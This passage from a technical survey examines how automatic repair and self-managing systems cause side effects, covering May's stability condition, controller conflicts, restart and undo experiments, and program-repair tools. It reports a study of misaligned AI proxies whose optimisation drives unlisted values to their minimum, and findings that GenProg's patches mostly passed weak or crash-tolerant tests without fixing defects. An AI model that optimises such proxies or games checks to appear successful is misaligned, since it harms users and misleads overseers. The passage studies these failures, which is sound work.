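In *Adaptation in Iterated and Serial Systems* (revised edition, 1960), Ashby looked at what happens when one part, A, starts to affect another, B. If only A's trial settings disturb B, B has to wait until A has finished searching, which roughly doubles the total time. If A's normal operation disturbs B, the delay can be almost indefinite, because B needs a setting that works in every condition A may produce. The second case applies to a database whose ordinary traffic disturbs the log manager, even after the database's own tuning is complete.

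The calculation assumes blind search. An autonomic manager with a reasonable diagnosis does much better than chance, and it can often detect that a repair has partly worked. Ashby's figures therefore do not predict how long real repairs take, but they help explain why engineers prefer repairs they can test and keep one at a time.

Ashby also described a kind of environment in which trial and error is useless even for a small system. He imagined connecting the homeostat to a relay that would do nothing until the machine reached one particular state, and would then release a powerful spring that dragged the magnets out of position. The machine would not avoid that state, because it would get no warning as it approached. Deleting the last usable backup is similar, because the disk shows no sign of trouble until the copy is gone, and no further trial can bring it back.

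### May's stability condition

In 1970 Ashby and M. R. Gardner used a computer to test randomly connected systems of 4, 7 and 10 variables. As they added connections, the systems seemed to change suddenly from stable to unstable. Two years later Robert May derived a formula for this change in large systems. He was studying ecosystems, so each variable stood for the population of a species, but the mathematics does not depend on what the variables represent.

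May started with a system in balance and asked what happens after a small disturbance. If the variables did not interact, each would return to its balance value at the same rate, and he used that rate to fix the unit of time. He then added interactions at random. Each variable affects any other with probability C, which ecologists call connectance. The effect is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its typical size is σ, the square root of the average squared strength. For large n, the system almost certainly recovers from the disturbance if

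σ√(nC) < 1

and almost certainly does not if the left side is greater than 1.

Any small disturbance is a mixture of basic patterns, each of which grows or shrinks at a rate given by a number called its eigenvalue. As Allesina and Tang (2012) explain, the eigenvalues of a large random system fill a disc. In May's units, its centre is at −1 and its radius is σ√(nC). A pattern shrinks if its eigenvalue lies to the left of zero. More variables (n), more connections (C) or stronger interactions (σ) widen the disc, and once the radius passes 1, part of the disc lies to the right of zero and some patterns grow.

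Suppose each managed variable affects a tenth of the others, with a typical strength of 0.2. With 200 variables the left side of the condition is 0.89, so the system recovers. With 250 it is exactly 1, and with 300 it is 1.10. If the typical strength falls to 0.1, the limit rises from 250 variables to 1,000.

The cooling room reached its limit much sooner than May's condition would predict. Its interactions have a strength of 0.1 and connect every pair of variables, so the condition would allow almost 100 variables, compared with 15 in the example. The difference comes from the signs of the interactions. In the room, all the corrections push a rack the same way, so their combined effect grows in proportion to n. In May's model, positive and negative effects partly cancel, so the total grows only with the square root of n.

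Under May's formula, whether a growing system becomes unstable also depends on how its connections increase. If C stays the same, each new variable connects to a fixed share of the others, and a large enough system becomes unstable. If each variable affects a fixed number of others, say ten, then nC is always ten and the condition no longer depends on n.

### Objections to random connections

Ecologists had an obvious reason to doubt May's result. Jacquet et al. (2016) point out that complex ecosystems, including tropical forests and coral reefs, are common in nature, and that this had led others to suppose that complexity increases stability. Real food webs are not a random sample of all possible webs, because those that exist today have survived many disturbances, while fragile ones have presumably disappeared.

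The pattern of interactions can determine whether a larger system is stable. In *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, Allesina and Tang extend May's analysis to particular kinds of relationship. Predator-prey relationships stabilize a system, because a rise in prey feeds the predators, which then reduce the prey. Competition and mutual benefit destabilize it. Networks of predators and prey can be stable at any size if each pair is tightly coupled. Two realistic features, the structure of a real food web and a large majority of weak interactions, each made these networks less likely to be stable. In some models with other growth laws, a system needs a minimum number of variables to be stable.

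Computer systems differ from May's model in further ways. Engineers choose most of the connections and can remove them. Many variables are switches or have fixed limits, while the model describes small, smooth changes around an equilibrium. Stability is also a weaker requirement than safety, since a system that has deleted its backups can still be stable.

Survival is also weaker evidence of stability in a self-repairing system than in a forest. A configuration that has run for three years has been through many disturbances, but each automatic reconfiguration replaces part of it with something newer. A system that often changes its own connections may therefore behave more like May's random systems than a fixed system does, depending on how closely its designers restrict the changes.

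### Goals that nobody listed

Ashby and May studied whether a system reaches a stable state. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines where a system ends up when its goals leave out something people value.

The model describes the world by L attributes, such as the speed, cost and recoverability of a storage system. People prefer more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. People cannot list everything they care about, so they give the machine a proxy, a goal that includes only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L. The machine then changes the world step by step to increase the proxy as far as it can.

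Their recommender system example has four attributes. Utility, the measure of what people want, is the sum of the four values, and the squares of the values cannot add up to more than 100. The same arithmetic can describe a storage system whose attributes are speed, economy, recoverability and up-to-date logs. Suppose no value can fall below zero and the manager's goal includes only speed and economy.

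| Stage | Speed | Economy | Recoverability | Logs | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the manager helps, because the system was slow and expensive. The manager should stop midway, but it continues because the proxy is still rising. By the end, the system is worse than it was at the start, and recoverability and logging are at their lowest possible values.

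The paper's first theorem is that every omitted attribute ends at its minimum if the optimization converges to a final state. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy, so the optimization would not have converged.

Losing an unimportant attribute may be acceptable, but the second theorem identifies when the loss must be serious. For any level of utility, however low, complete optimization of any proxy that omits an attribute pushes utility to that level or below if the omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whenever the states that are both possible and at least as good as a given level form a bounded region, meaning that moving far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are a typical cause, since each extra millisecond saved is worth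 less than the last, while each further loss of recoverability does more harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that harm is not guaranteed without the bounded region.

The theorem gives no formula for how side effects grow with the number of variables, and a single omitted attribute is enough for its result to hold. The number of variables matters indirectly, because people can write down only so many goals. A team that can specify 20 goals omits 5 attributes in a system where 25 matter, and 180 in a system where 200 matter. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) reaches a similar view by comparing machine goals with legal contracts, which cannot cover every circumstance. It treats misspecified goals as a fundamental problem and not merely as poor engineering.

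Many repair systems do not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes a machine that keeps increasing its proxy, but a rule that restarts a stopped service does nothing more once the service is running. A manager set to keep reads below 10 milliseconds can also stop when it reaches the target. If the system has spare capacity, the manager may not need to take resources from another function. The result applies more directly to self-optimization, where a manager continually looks for improvements, and to repair systems that score possible fixes and choose the highest-scoring one.

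Two goals can still conflict when both are listed. Kephart's 2005 paper describes a database that must answer queries quickly and complete a full backup every 24 hours. One component decides the queries need 25 percent more bandwidth and 10 percent more memory. Another decides the backup must start immediately and run at high priority. The two decisions use different terms and may come at different times, so the database may not detect that they compete for the same resources.

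Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first forbids the machine to change any attribute that its proxy goal leaves out. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but the machine has to leave alone a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. The second lets people revise the proxy at regular intervals to name the attributes that matter most in the current state. This guarantees improvement for a while if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the machine could waste resources, it could destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, and the safest policy would be to switch it off immediately.

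### Nearly decomposable systems

The case for slower growth starts with how complex systems are usually organized. In 1962 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon argued that many of them are nearly decomposable, meaning that they consist of groups whose members interact strongly with one another but only weakly with members of other groups. He gave the example of a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperatures within a room even out quickly, while differences between rooms last much longer. Over a short period, each room behaves almost independently of the others.

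Ashby had made a similar observation about everyday surroundings. Dipping his pen in the inkwell affected hardly anything else in the room, and opening the door might move a few sheets of paper but not the chairs or the books. He concluded that living things can adapt to a complicated world because most of its variables affect only a few others directly.

The cooling example shows how much this can help. A hundred racks in one room would diverge rapidly, but ten rooms of ten racks would settle if a correction reached racks in other rooms at a strength of 0.001 instead of 0.1. The total correction per degree of error would then be 0.8 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.09), or about 1.59, well below the limit of 2. The site could grow to 60 rooms and 600 racks and still settle. At 61 rooms it would reach the limit, so weak connections only postpone the problem unless they also become weaker as the site grows.

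May found that grouping connections into blocks also made random systems more likely to be stable. Using Gardner and Ashby's results, he compared systems of 12 species in which 15 percent of all possible connections existed. Practically none of the systems were stable when the connections were spread at random, but 35 percent were stable when the connections lay inside three separate blocks of four species.

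Software engineers also divide programs into modules with narrow interfaces, so computer systems should often be nearly decomposable. Shared resources weaken this separation, because two programs that exchange no data may still compete for the same disk or depend on the same service to look up network addresses. Repairs can also add connections. When a manager moves traffic from a failed group of servers to a healthy one, the load on the healthy group begins to depend on the condition of the failed group.

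### How many factors it takes to cause a failure

Data on software failures also suggest that the problem is less difficult than the enormous number of possible states implies. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) analysed faults in a large distributed system and compared them with results from other fields. For each failure, they counted how many conditions had to occur together to trigger it. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when its power is on "High" and its timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two.

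They found that combinations of relatively few conditions caused the failures. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) cite other investigations in which tests covering every pair of values could have found between 50 and 97 percent of the faults. At the lower end, finding the other half of the faults would require testing combinations of three or more conditions, or using some other kind of test.

Program structure helps explain why failures commonly involve only a few conditions. Kuhn (2012) describes a failure that occurred when an altitude adjustment was at 0 metres and the flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. The faulty instruction sits inside a test of the flow, which sits inside a test of the altitude. A failure that needed six conditions would usually require six nested tests, and programmers seldom nest tests that deeply. Kacker, Kuhn and colleagues (2012), in *Combinatorial Testing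 for Software Used in Metrology*, make the general point that many factors may affect a program's behaviour, but only a few contribute to any one failure.

This makes testing much cheaper, because one test covers many pairs at once. Three on/off switches have eight states, but four tests are enough to include every combination of every pair:

- all three switches on
- only the first on
- only the second on
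- only the third on

For any two of the switches, these tests include both on, both off, and each one on without the other.

 For 20 switches, 8 well-chosen tests can do the same job, compared with 1,048,576 for every state. For 1,000 switches, 14 are enough.

Covering larger combinations takes more tests, but far fewer than covering every state. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that if no fault takes more than a certain number of conditions to trigger, testing all combinations of that size is effectively as good as testing everything. This holds for variables with a few discrete values. For a memory limit or a timeout, someone has to choose which values to try. In an interview with LogiGear (*D. Richard Kuhn*), Kuhn suggested that covering all combinations of four to six factors would probably catch almost all errors, but added that this came with many caveats.

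Tests covering every pair of settings would still miss a deleted backup if none of them checked the backups. Feedback failures can also differ in form from the failures in these data. The cooling room diverges only when all 17 managers are running, because each contributes a little to the overcorrection, so every test of up to six managers, with the rest switched off, would pass.

### Gain, delay and new managers

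Changing how the managers act can greatly raise or lower the limit of 15 racks.

| Version of the cooling room | Most racks that still settle |
|---|---|
| Original (gain 0.8, coupling 0.1) | 15 |
| Coupling halved to 0.05 | 30 |
| Gain halved to 0.4 | 40 |
| Original, with readings one minute old | 3 |
| Gain halved, with readings one minute old | 15 |
| Managers take turns, each using a fresh reading | no limit |

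Old readings do so much harm because a manager keeps correcting an error that its last action already removed. With a delay of one minute, the total correction per degree must stay below 1 instead of 2. Halving the gain compensates for this lower limit, but a single rack then keeps 60 percent of its error after the first correction, compared with 20 percent before. Ashby noticed the same tension in his homeostat. If the machine changed its settings too soon, a successful trial had no time to produce a visible result, and if it waited too long, a bad trial could do serious damage.

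Taking turns removes the limit in this example because each manager's correction accounts for those already made. However, a full round of corrections takes longer with every added rack. Some autonomic systems cannot wait that long during an outage, and Horn's preference for immediate action encourages designers to use high gain and simultaneous repairs.

None of these changes protects an attribute that no manager monitors. The cooling units could settle while drawing power that the backup servers need. Adding a manager for the unmonitored attribute raises n, and in a tightly coupled system one more manager may stop the system from settling. A fixed limit, such as a cap on the power that the cooling units may draw, protects the backup servers without adding another control loop that reacts to the others.

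## Experiments on running systems: restarts, live patches and competing managers

The cooling room is an invented example, but researchers have also tested automatic repair on real software by deliberately breaking working systems and letting the repair run. Their experiments range from restarting a single program to running two managers on the same servers. Most measured how quickly service returned, and fewer checked whether the repaired system still gave correct answers.

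### Restarting part of a ground station

*Reducing Recovery Time in a Small Recursively Restartable System* (Candea, Cutler and colleagues, 2002) describes automated restarts in Mercury, a Stanford ground station that communicated with two small satellites. Five programs ran the station: one calculated the satellite's position, one pointed the antennas, one tuned the radios, one translated commands for the radio hardware, and a message bus connected the other four. The operators already fixed most failures by restarting something, so the researchers automated the restarts. A failure detector sent each program a message every second, and a recovery program restarted any that stopped replying.

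The team killed each program 100 times and timed the recovery. At first, any failure restarted the whole station. They then tried restarting only the failed program, and finally adjusted which programs restarted together.

| Failed program | Whole station restarts | Failed program restarts alone | After regrouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message bus | 24.75 s | 5.73 s | 5.73 s |
| Radio tuner | 24.75 s | 5.59 s | 5.59 s |
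| Position calculator | 24.75 s | 9.50 s | 6.25 s |
| Antenna tracker | 24.75 s | 9.76 s | 6.11 s |
| Radio translator | 24.75 s | 20.93 s | 5.76 s or 21.24 s |

The position calculator and the antenna tracker took longer than expected to recover because restarting either one broke the other. The two programs synchronized at startup, so a restarted calculator waited for a tracker that was not ready to synchronize, and the tracker then failed too. The recovery program treated this as a new fault and restarted the tracker. Restarting both programs together solved the problem.

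The radio translator crashed about every ten minutes and took 21 seconds to restart, mostly because it had to negotiate with the radio hardware. The team split it into a stable part, which held the hardware connection, and an unreliable part, which did the translating and could restart in under six seconds. However, each crash of the unreliable part cut its link to the stable part. After enough lost links the stable part failed too, which a test with a single crash would have missed. The cause was probably bugs in how the stable part handled lost links.

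Candea and colleagues also tested the effect of mistaken diagnoses. Some failures of the stable part could be fixed only by restarting both parts. When the recovery program wrongly restarted only one part 30 percent of the time, recovery from these failures took an average of 29.19 seconds, longer than restarting the whole station. Always restarting both parts reduced the average to 21.63 seconds. In each case, people had to discover the coupling and write it into the restart plan because the software could not yet learn it.

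Mercury was easy to restart because its programs kept almost nothing important in memory and its permanent data did not change while a satellite was overhead. The team also assumed that a restart could cure every failure, which matched their experience with this station but would not hold for most business systems.

### Microreboots on an auction site

In *Microreboot*, Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues tested an auction site in 2004 that imitated eBay and held 132,000 items and 1.5 million bids. A microreboot restarts one component of a program, such as the part that registers new users, while the rest keeps working. Most components restarted in 0.4 to 0.6 seconds. Five that depended on one another had to restart as a group, which took 0.8 seconds. Restarting the whole server process took 19 seconds.

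The team simulated 500 customers and injected three faults, ten minutes apart. Restarting the process to recover caused an average of 3,917 failed requests per fault, compared with 78 for microreboots. While the registration component restarted, customers could still browse, search and bid.

These experiments also checked for wrong answers unusually well. One of the two fault detectors sent every request to the damaged site and to an intact copy on another machine, then compared the responses. It could detect errors that produce no error message, such as a changed dollar amount in a bid.

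Candea and colleagues tried 26 kinds of fault, including deadlocks, memory leaks and corrupted data. In 19 of them, service returned after a microreboot or without any repair. For 4 of those 19, the worst cases left wrong entries in the database that a person had to correct. An experiment that measured only uptime would still have counted all 19 as successes. All four faults involved values that looked valid but were wrong, such as two users' swapped identifiers. A restart stops such a fault from doing more damage but leaves the entries it has already written, and restarting the full process did no better. The team therefore distinguishes "resuscitation", when the site can serve everyone again, from recovery, when its data are also correct.

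Fast restarts also reduce the harm from false alarms. Forty-nine unnecessary microreboots followed by one necessary one caused about 3,900 requests to fail, roughly as many as a single process restart. A detector that triggered microreboots could therefore raise false alarms 98 percent of the time and do no more harm than a perfect detector that triggered process restarts. This supports Fox's advice to keep recovery simple and undisruptive, at least for restarts that lose no important data.

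Restarting one server also affects the others, because they take over its traffic. The team doubled the load and, while one server recovered, counted the requests that took longer than eight seconds, a common limit for users' patience.

| Servers in the cluster | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow requests, process restart | 3,227 | 530 | 55 | 9 |
| Slow requests, microreboot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

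This side effect shrank as the system grew, because more healthy servers shared the extra work. Larger systems are therefore not always more dangerous to repair. However, this result applies to identical, interchangeable servers, and adding those is different from adding settings that affect one another.

### Why important state must be outside the restarted part

Restarting a component erases whatever it holds in memory. Suppose a bidding component confirms a bid to the customer but waits a few seconds before writing it to the database. A restart during those seconds loses a bid that the customer believes is in place.

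The auction site avoided this by keeping important data outside its components. Bids and accounts were in a database, which cancelled any half-finished transaction when a component restarted. Session data, such as who was logged in and which items they had selected, was in a separate store, and the team tried two versions of it. The first ran inside the server process and survived microreboots but not process restarts. After a process restart, users' sessions were lost and requests kept failing. The second ran on separate machines and survived both, but it raised the average response time from about 15 to 28 milliseconds.

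A smaller restart can be less safe than a larger one. If two components share data in memory and one restarts halfway through changing it, the other continues with the half-changed version. A full restart would discard the data. Candea and colleagues demonstrated a similar problem with a database lock, which prevents other programs from changing the same records. One component took a lock and shared its database connection with another. When the first restarted, the second kept the connection open, so the lock stayed in place until the database session timed out. A full restart would have closed the connection and released the lock immediately.

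Automatic retries need the same care. The site could hide many microreboots by telling a customer's browser to repeat the request two seconds later. This is safe only for idempotent requests, which have the same effect whether they run once or twice. Viewing an item is idempotent, but adding a new bid may not be.

In his doctoral dissertation, which covers both systems, Candea points out that these recoveries did not fix any bugs. The recoveries leave the code unchanged, which limits what they can break but also means the fault can return.

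### Undoing damage on an e-mail server

Restarts cannot repair damage to stored data. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) addresses this problem with an e-mail server that an operator could return to an earlier state, repair, and bring up to date without losing the mail that had arrived since then.

1. *Rewind.* The server restores everything on disk, including the operating system, to a copy from before the damage.
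2. *Repair.* The operator fixes the cause, for example by correcting a spam filter or removing a bad upgrade.
3. *Replay.* The server repeats what its users did after that point, this time on the repaired system.

Replay works because the server records what users wanted, such as "deliver this message" or "delete that one", rather than the results. If a faulty filter rejected a message the first time, the corrected filter can accept it during replay. Restoring an ordinary backup would lose the message.

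Brown and Patterson measured the overhead with simulated traffic from 10,000 users. The median mailbox session took about half a second longer. Rewinding took nearly ten minutes, mostly because the researchers had to work around the limits of their storage device, whose own restore function took only eight seconds. Replay ran 1.3 times as fast as the original traffic, so half an hour of peak activity would take about 23 minutes to replay. The server held incoming mail during this time and delivered it afterwards.

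Rewinding a disk does not change what people outside the system have already seen. If the faulty filter rejects a message and the sender receives a failure notice, the sender may telephone instead or send a corrected version. The server therefore never delivers a message during replay if it has already reported the failure as final. To leave time for a repair, it first sends a provisional notice and waits about four hours before sending the final one. If replay changes the text of a message that a user has read and deleted, the server cancels the deletion and explains why, since the user might have kept the changed message.

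Outgoing mail is even harder to undo, because the message is already on someone else's computer. Brown and Patterson did not try to unsend it. The same limit applies to an automatic repair that transfers money or gives a stranger access to private files. A rollback can correct the company's own records, but it cannot return the money or change what the stranger has already learned.

Replay also leaves out some changes that should have been kept. The prototype recorded 13 kinds of user action but not administrative ones, such as creating or closing an account. If an administrator closed a dismissed employee's account on Tuesday, a rewind to Monday would reopen it, and replay would not close it again. Administrators could repeat such changes by hand if they remembered them. Brown and Patterson acknowledged in an earlier paper on the design, *Rewind, Repair, Replay*, that recoverable changes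 are hard to separate from unrecoverable ones.

The 2003 tests measured speed and storage but not whether operators recovered better with the undo tool. Brown, Chung and colleagues (2004) then tested it with human participants and found that it made the service more dependable, though some of the tool's behaviour needed improvement.

### Continuing past a memory error

Restart and undo return a system to an earlier state, while live repair changes what a program does as it runs. In *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing* (2004), Rinard, Cadar and colleagues proposed a simple form of live repair that lets a program ignore its own memory errors.

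The programming language C does not stop a program from writing past the end of a block of memory reserved for its data. Such a write can overwrite whatever is stored next to the block, and attackers use this to take control of servers. The usual safe response is to stop the program, which also stops the service. Rinard and colleagues built a compiler that adds a check to each memory access, so that the program discards invalid writes, receives made-up values for invalid reads, and continues running.

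They applied the technique to several widely used Linux servers and reported that known attacks based on memory errors no longer worked against them. This is good evidence that the technique protects against those attacks, but it does not establish how the technique affects the servers' other results.

Two invented cases show the difference. A mail server receives an address that is too long and discards the extra characters. This is safe because the shortened address does not exist, so a later check rejects it, and the server moves on to the next message, which does not depend on the last one. An ordering program tries to store ten prices in a block with room for eight. It discards the last two and later reads a made-up zero for each. No later check catches the zeros, so the program sends the customer a bill that is too low, and the error enters the accounts.

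### ClearView and its red team

ClearView, presented in *Automatically patching errors in deployed software* (Perkins, Kim and colleagues, 2009), chooses its repairs more carefully. It is designed to patch Windows programs without their source code or human help, and it works in five steps.

1. It observes normal runs and learns invariants, which are statements that were true every time, such as "this length is never negative".
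2. Error detectors identify runs that go wrong.
3. ClearView looks for learned invariants that those runs broke.
4. It creates candidate patches that make a broken invariant true again, either by changing a value or by changing which instructions run next.
5. It applies a patch, watches the program continue, and keeps the patch that works best.

If an attack makes the length −1, for example, one patch could set it to 0 and another could skip the instructions that use it.

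In the trial, an outside red team whose job was to defeat ClearView attacked a protected program with ten exploits. For seven, ClearView produced patches that let the program survive the attack and process later inputs correctly enough to continue. It produced no successful patch for the other three during the exercise. The red team also tried to make ClearView install a harmful patch, but ClearView identified and discarded both damaging and ineffective patches.

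An adversary makes this a harder test than one in which the designers choose all the faults. It also tests side effects directly, because the red team was trying to make the system produce a damaging patch. But a patch can survive an attack without being correct. A later analysis counted successful patches for nine of the ten vulnerabilities and confirmed that at least four of the nine were correct. Some of the others may be plausible but wrong in ways nobody checked.

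Learning from normal runs poses a particular risk to critical functions that a program rarely uses, such as disaster recovery, because those runs are unlikely to include them. For example, an accounting program's learning runs might contain sales but no refunds, and ClearView could learn from them that amounts are never negative. If an attack later broke that invariant, a patch that replaced negative amounts with zero would stop the attack but also erase every refund. The program would keep running, so monitoring for crashes would miss the error, and nobody would notice it until they processed a refund and checked the result.

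### Two energy-saving managers in conflict

The repairs so far came from one system acting alone. *Integrating Adaptive Components* (Heo, Henriksson and colleagues, 2007) studied two automatic policies sharing a farm of web servers. One policy turned off unneeded servers, and the other slowed down the servers' processors. Each policy saved energy when used alone, but together they conflicted and wasted it.

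The conflict builds up in four steps.

1. Traffic is light, so the speed manager slows the processors.
2. A slower server takes longer over each request and is therefore busy for more of the time.
3. The switching manager treats a busy server as a sign that there are too few, and turns on another.
4. The work now spreads over more servers, each of which is less busy, so the speed manager slows them all again.

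A simplified calculation shows the effect on power use. A farm of ten servers has enough work to fully occupy 2.25 of them at top speed. Each running server uses 100 watts, plus 150 watts multiplied by the cube of its speed, where top speed is 1. The switching manager adds a server whenever the running servers are more than 75 percent busy. The speed manager sets their speed so that they are 80 percent busy.

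| Arrangement | Servers on | Speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| No energy saving | 10 | 100% | 2,500 W |
| Switching manager alone | 3 | 100% | 750 W |
| Speed manager alone | 10 | 28% | 1,033 W |
| Both managers, uncoordinated | 10 | 28% | 1,033 W |
| Number and speed chosen together | 4 | 70% | 609 W |

Adding the speed manager to a farm that already has the switching manager raises power use by 38 percent, even though the two managers' targets differ by only five percentage points. If the speed manager aimed for 70 percent instead of 80, a farm that started with three servers at full speed would keep all three running at full speed.

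Engineers can predict this kind of conflict by tracing the direction of each effect. Abdelzaher, Diao and colleagues (2008) distinguish negative feedback, which opposes a change, from positive feedback, which reinforces it, and ask whether parts that are stable alone can form an unstable whole. Their paper, *Introduction to Control Theory*, is a conference tutorial that one of Heo's co-authors helped to give. In the server farm, adding servers leaves each with less work, so one manager lowers their speed. The slower servers are busier, so the other manager adds more, which makes the loop a case of positive feedback. Engineers need a map of both managers to find this loop, since neither manager contains all of it.

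The remedy is to make the two decisions together. In the example, a coordinator compares every combination of server count and speed that keeps the servers no more than 80 percent busy. It finds that four servers at 70 percent speed use the least power, a combination neither manager would have reached by following its own rule.

### IBM's coordinator

IBM had the same problem with managers for power and performance. In *Coordinating multiple autonomic managers to achieve specified power-performance tradeoffs*, Kephart, Chan and colleagues (2007) worked with a small real system that processed web transactions. They kept the managers separate rather than replacing them with one central controller, and an administrator wrote a utility function to score each combination of power use and performance.

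Slides by IBM Research (2009) show how a coordinator can use such a function. For each possible number of running servers, it gets the expected response time from the performance manager and the expected power use from the power manager. It puts both estimates into the function and selects the number of servers with the highest score. One manager can also hand control of a particular server to the other, which prevents both from acting on it at once. According to the slides, unexpected behaviour can emerge when managers do not communicate.

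This works only if both managers can predict the effects of a change before making it. A manager that can only react to current readings cannot answer the coordinator's query. Like the proxy goals in the previous section, the utility function protects only what it includes. If it leaves out backups, the coordinator may turn off a server that the nightly backup needs.

*Discrete control for ensuring consistency between multiple autonomic managers* instead treats coordination as controlling when each manager may act. For example, a rule could forbid the switching manager from adding a server while a speed change is still taking effect. Such rules don't need a common score for power and performance, but someone must know which actions conflict.

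### Conflicts between Kubernetes controllers

Kubernetes has made conflicts between controllers a common engineering problem, because a single cluster runs many controllers that change the same objects. The Anvil proofs described earlier do not cover custom controllers outside their model, so researchers have also used testing and simulation to look for conflicts.

*Kivi* models controllers and outside events as separate processes and checks every order in which their steps can occur. An administrator states what should remain true, and the tool searches for a sequence of events that violates it. It covers four kinds of problem: programs in the wrong places, the wrong number of copies, objects that start or stop when they should not, and oscillation. In one example of oscillation, a controller moves a program to the emptiest machine, another removes it because running it there breaks a placement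 rule, and the first puts it back.

When the tool finds a violation, it returns a minimal example so engineers can see how few events can cause the failure. The 2024 version of *Kivi* reported two previously unknown problems in the source code of Kubernetes controllers. This shows that harmful interactions exist in widely used software, but it doesn't show how often they occur in running clusters.

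Individual controllers also have many faults. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Reliability Testing For Cluster Management Controllers*, used an automatic tool to test ten popular controllers and found 46 serious bugs. Developers had confirmed 35 of them and fixed 22 when the paper appeared. Only 3.5 percent of the tool's reports were false alarms. Some bugs violated safety, meaning that a controller did something it never should, and others violated liveness, meaning that it never finished what it should do. Ordinary use and testing had evidently missed many bugs in these controllers.

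More recent work tries to prevent some of these failures while the cluster is running. A controller normally reads the cluster's state, decides on a change and then makes it, but another controller may have changed the state in the meantime. *Garen* divides a controller's logic into small blocks and records which parts of the cluster's state each block depends on. It checks for conflicts only in those parts and tests the planned changes in a dry run before applying them. FriendliAI (2026), a company that presents the system on its website, says a change takes effect either completely or not at all.

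This should prevent errors caused by outdated readings and half-finished changes. It would not resolve the conflict between the two energy-saving managers, because each could read the current state correctly, complete its change, and still prompt the other to act. The conflict comes from their goals, so someone has to change the goals or add a coordinator.

### Small testbeds and chosen faults

The faults in these experiments may not resemble the ones that companies face. Candea and colleagues found no published systematic study of faults in production systems like their auction site, so they relied on advice from colleagues in industry. Companies that used the same server software would not share their applications. The team's largest cluster had eight servers, while eBay used about 2,000 at the time. Their heaviest test doubled the normal load, but CNN's website had collapsed under a twentyfold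 surge on 11 September 2001.

Rare side effects are also easy to miss. If a repair harms another function once in 1,000 attempts, an experiment with 100 repairs has about a 90 percent chance of showing no harm. On a cloud platform that makes 1,000 such repairs a day, the harm would occur about once a day.

The auction and e-mail tests were also short, at less than an hour each. A repair that stopped a monthly backup or damaged a year-end report would have looked successful throughout. Comparing the system with an intact copy would not have revealed the damage either, unless the simulated customers happened to use the damaged function.

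None of these experiments directly tests whether the danger grows with the number of managed variables. To test this, researchers would have to build versions of the same system with, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 settings under automatic control, inject the same faults into each, and count the changes to functions outside the repair. They would also need to vary the coupling separately from the number of settings, since the cluster results show that a repair can disrupt a larger system less than a small one.

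## Experiments on programs that repair code

Most of the repairs in the previous section left the source code unchanged. Since the late 2000s, researchers have also built tools that rewrite source code. The side effects of these repairs are easier to count, because a researcher can compare an automatic patch with the developers' own fix or run the patched program on tests that the repair tool was not given.

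### Locate, edit, test, keep

Most of these tools generate many candidate patches and test each one. The classic example is GenProg, which Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues evaluated in 2012 in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*. GenProg takes a C program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails because of the bug.

1. *Locate the fault.* GenProg records which statements each test runs. A statement that only failing tests run gets a weight of 1, a statement that passing tests run as well gets 0.1, and a statement that no test runs gets 0. GenProg then picks places to edit at random, according to these weights.
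2. *Propose edits.* It deletes the chosen statement, inserts another one before it, or replaces it. GenProg does not compose new statements. It copies them from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that a programmer who got something wrong in one place has often got it right in another.
3. *Run the tests.* Each candidate gets a score for the tests it passes, and the tests that failed at the start count double. To save time, GenProg first uses only a sample of the other tests and runs the full set on the best candidates.
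4. *Keep what passes.* High-scoring patches survive, exchange edits with one another and undergo further random changes. The search ends when a patch passes every test or the time runs out.

GenProg moves whole statements and never edits inside one. It could have fixed the one-character error in the backup function described earlier only if a line with the right comparison already existed elsewhere in the program.

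GenProg's loop uses the failing tests to define the bug and the passing tests to define everything that the repair must leave unchanged. It does not check whether a patch also works on inputs outside the tests. *Program Repair* (2022) says that a patch should, and describes detecting patches that don't as an open research problem.

### GenProg's 55 repairs

Le Goues and colleagues tried GenProg on 105 defects in eight open-source programs, which together had 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. They found the defects by searching each project's history for a version that passed a test an earlier version had failed, so developers had thought every defect worth fixing.

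GenProg reported repairs for 55 of the 105 bugs. A successful repair took 96 minutes on average and cost $7.32 in rented computing time. For comparison, the online backup company Tarsnap was paying outsiders an average of $17 for each non-trivial fix.

The tests covered the eight programs unevenly. The PHP language had 8,471 tests for about a million lines of code, or one for every 123 lines. Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, had 63 tests for 2.8 million lines, or one for every 45,000. A patch could change much of Wireshark without making any test fail.

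### What the patches did

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) ran the original tests on programs patched with each of the 414 patches GenProg had reported, and compared the outputs with the correct ones. Only 110 patches gave correct outputs, and the other 304 had been accepted by mistake.

All 304 came from two programs. In libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended without reporting an error, not that the image it produced was correct. In PHP, the script that ran the tests was itself written in PHP, and GenProg's test harness ran it on the newly patched version of PHP. A bad enough patch could crash the script, and the harness counted some crashes as a pass.

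Qi and colleagues then checked whether each remaining patch really fixed the defect. They did the same for two related tools, RSRepair and AE.

| Tool | Patches examined | Gave correct outputs on the tests | Of these, only removed functionality | Defects correctly repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 104 | 2 of 105 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 37 | 2 of 24 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 22 | 3 of 105 |

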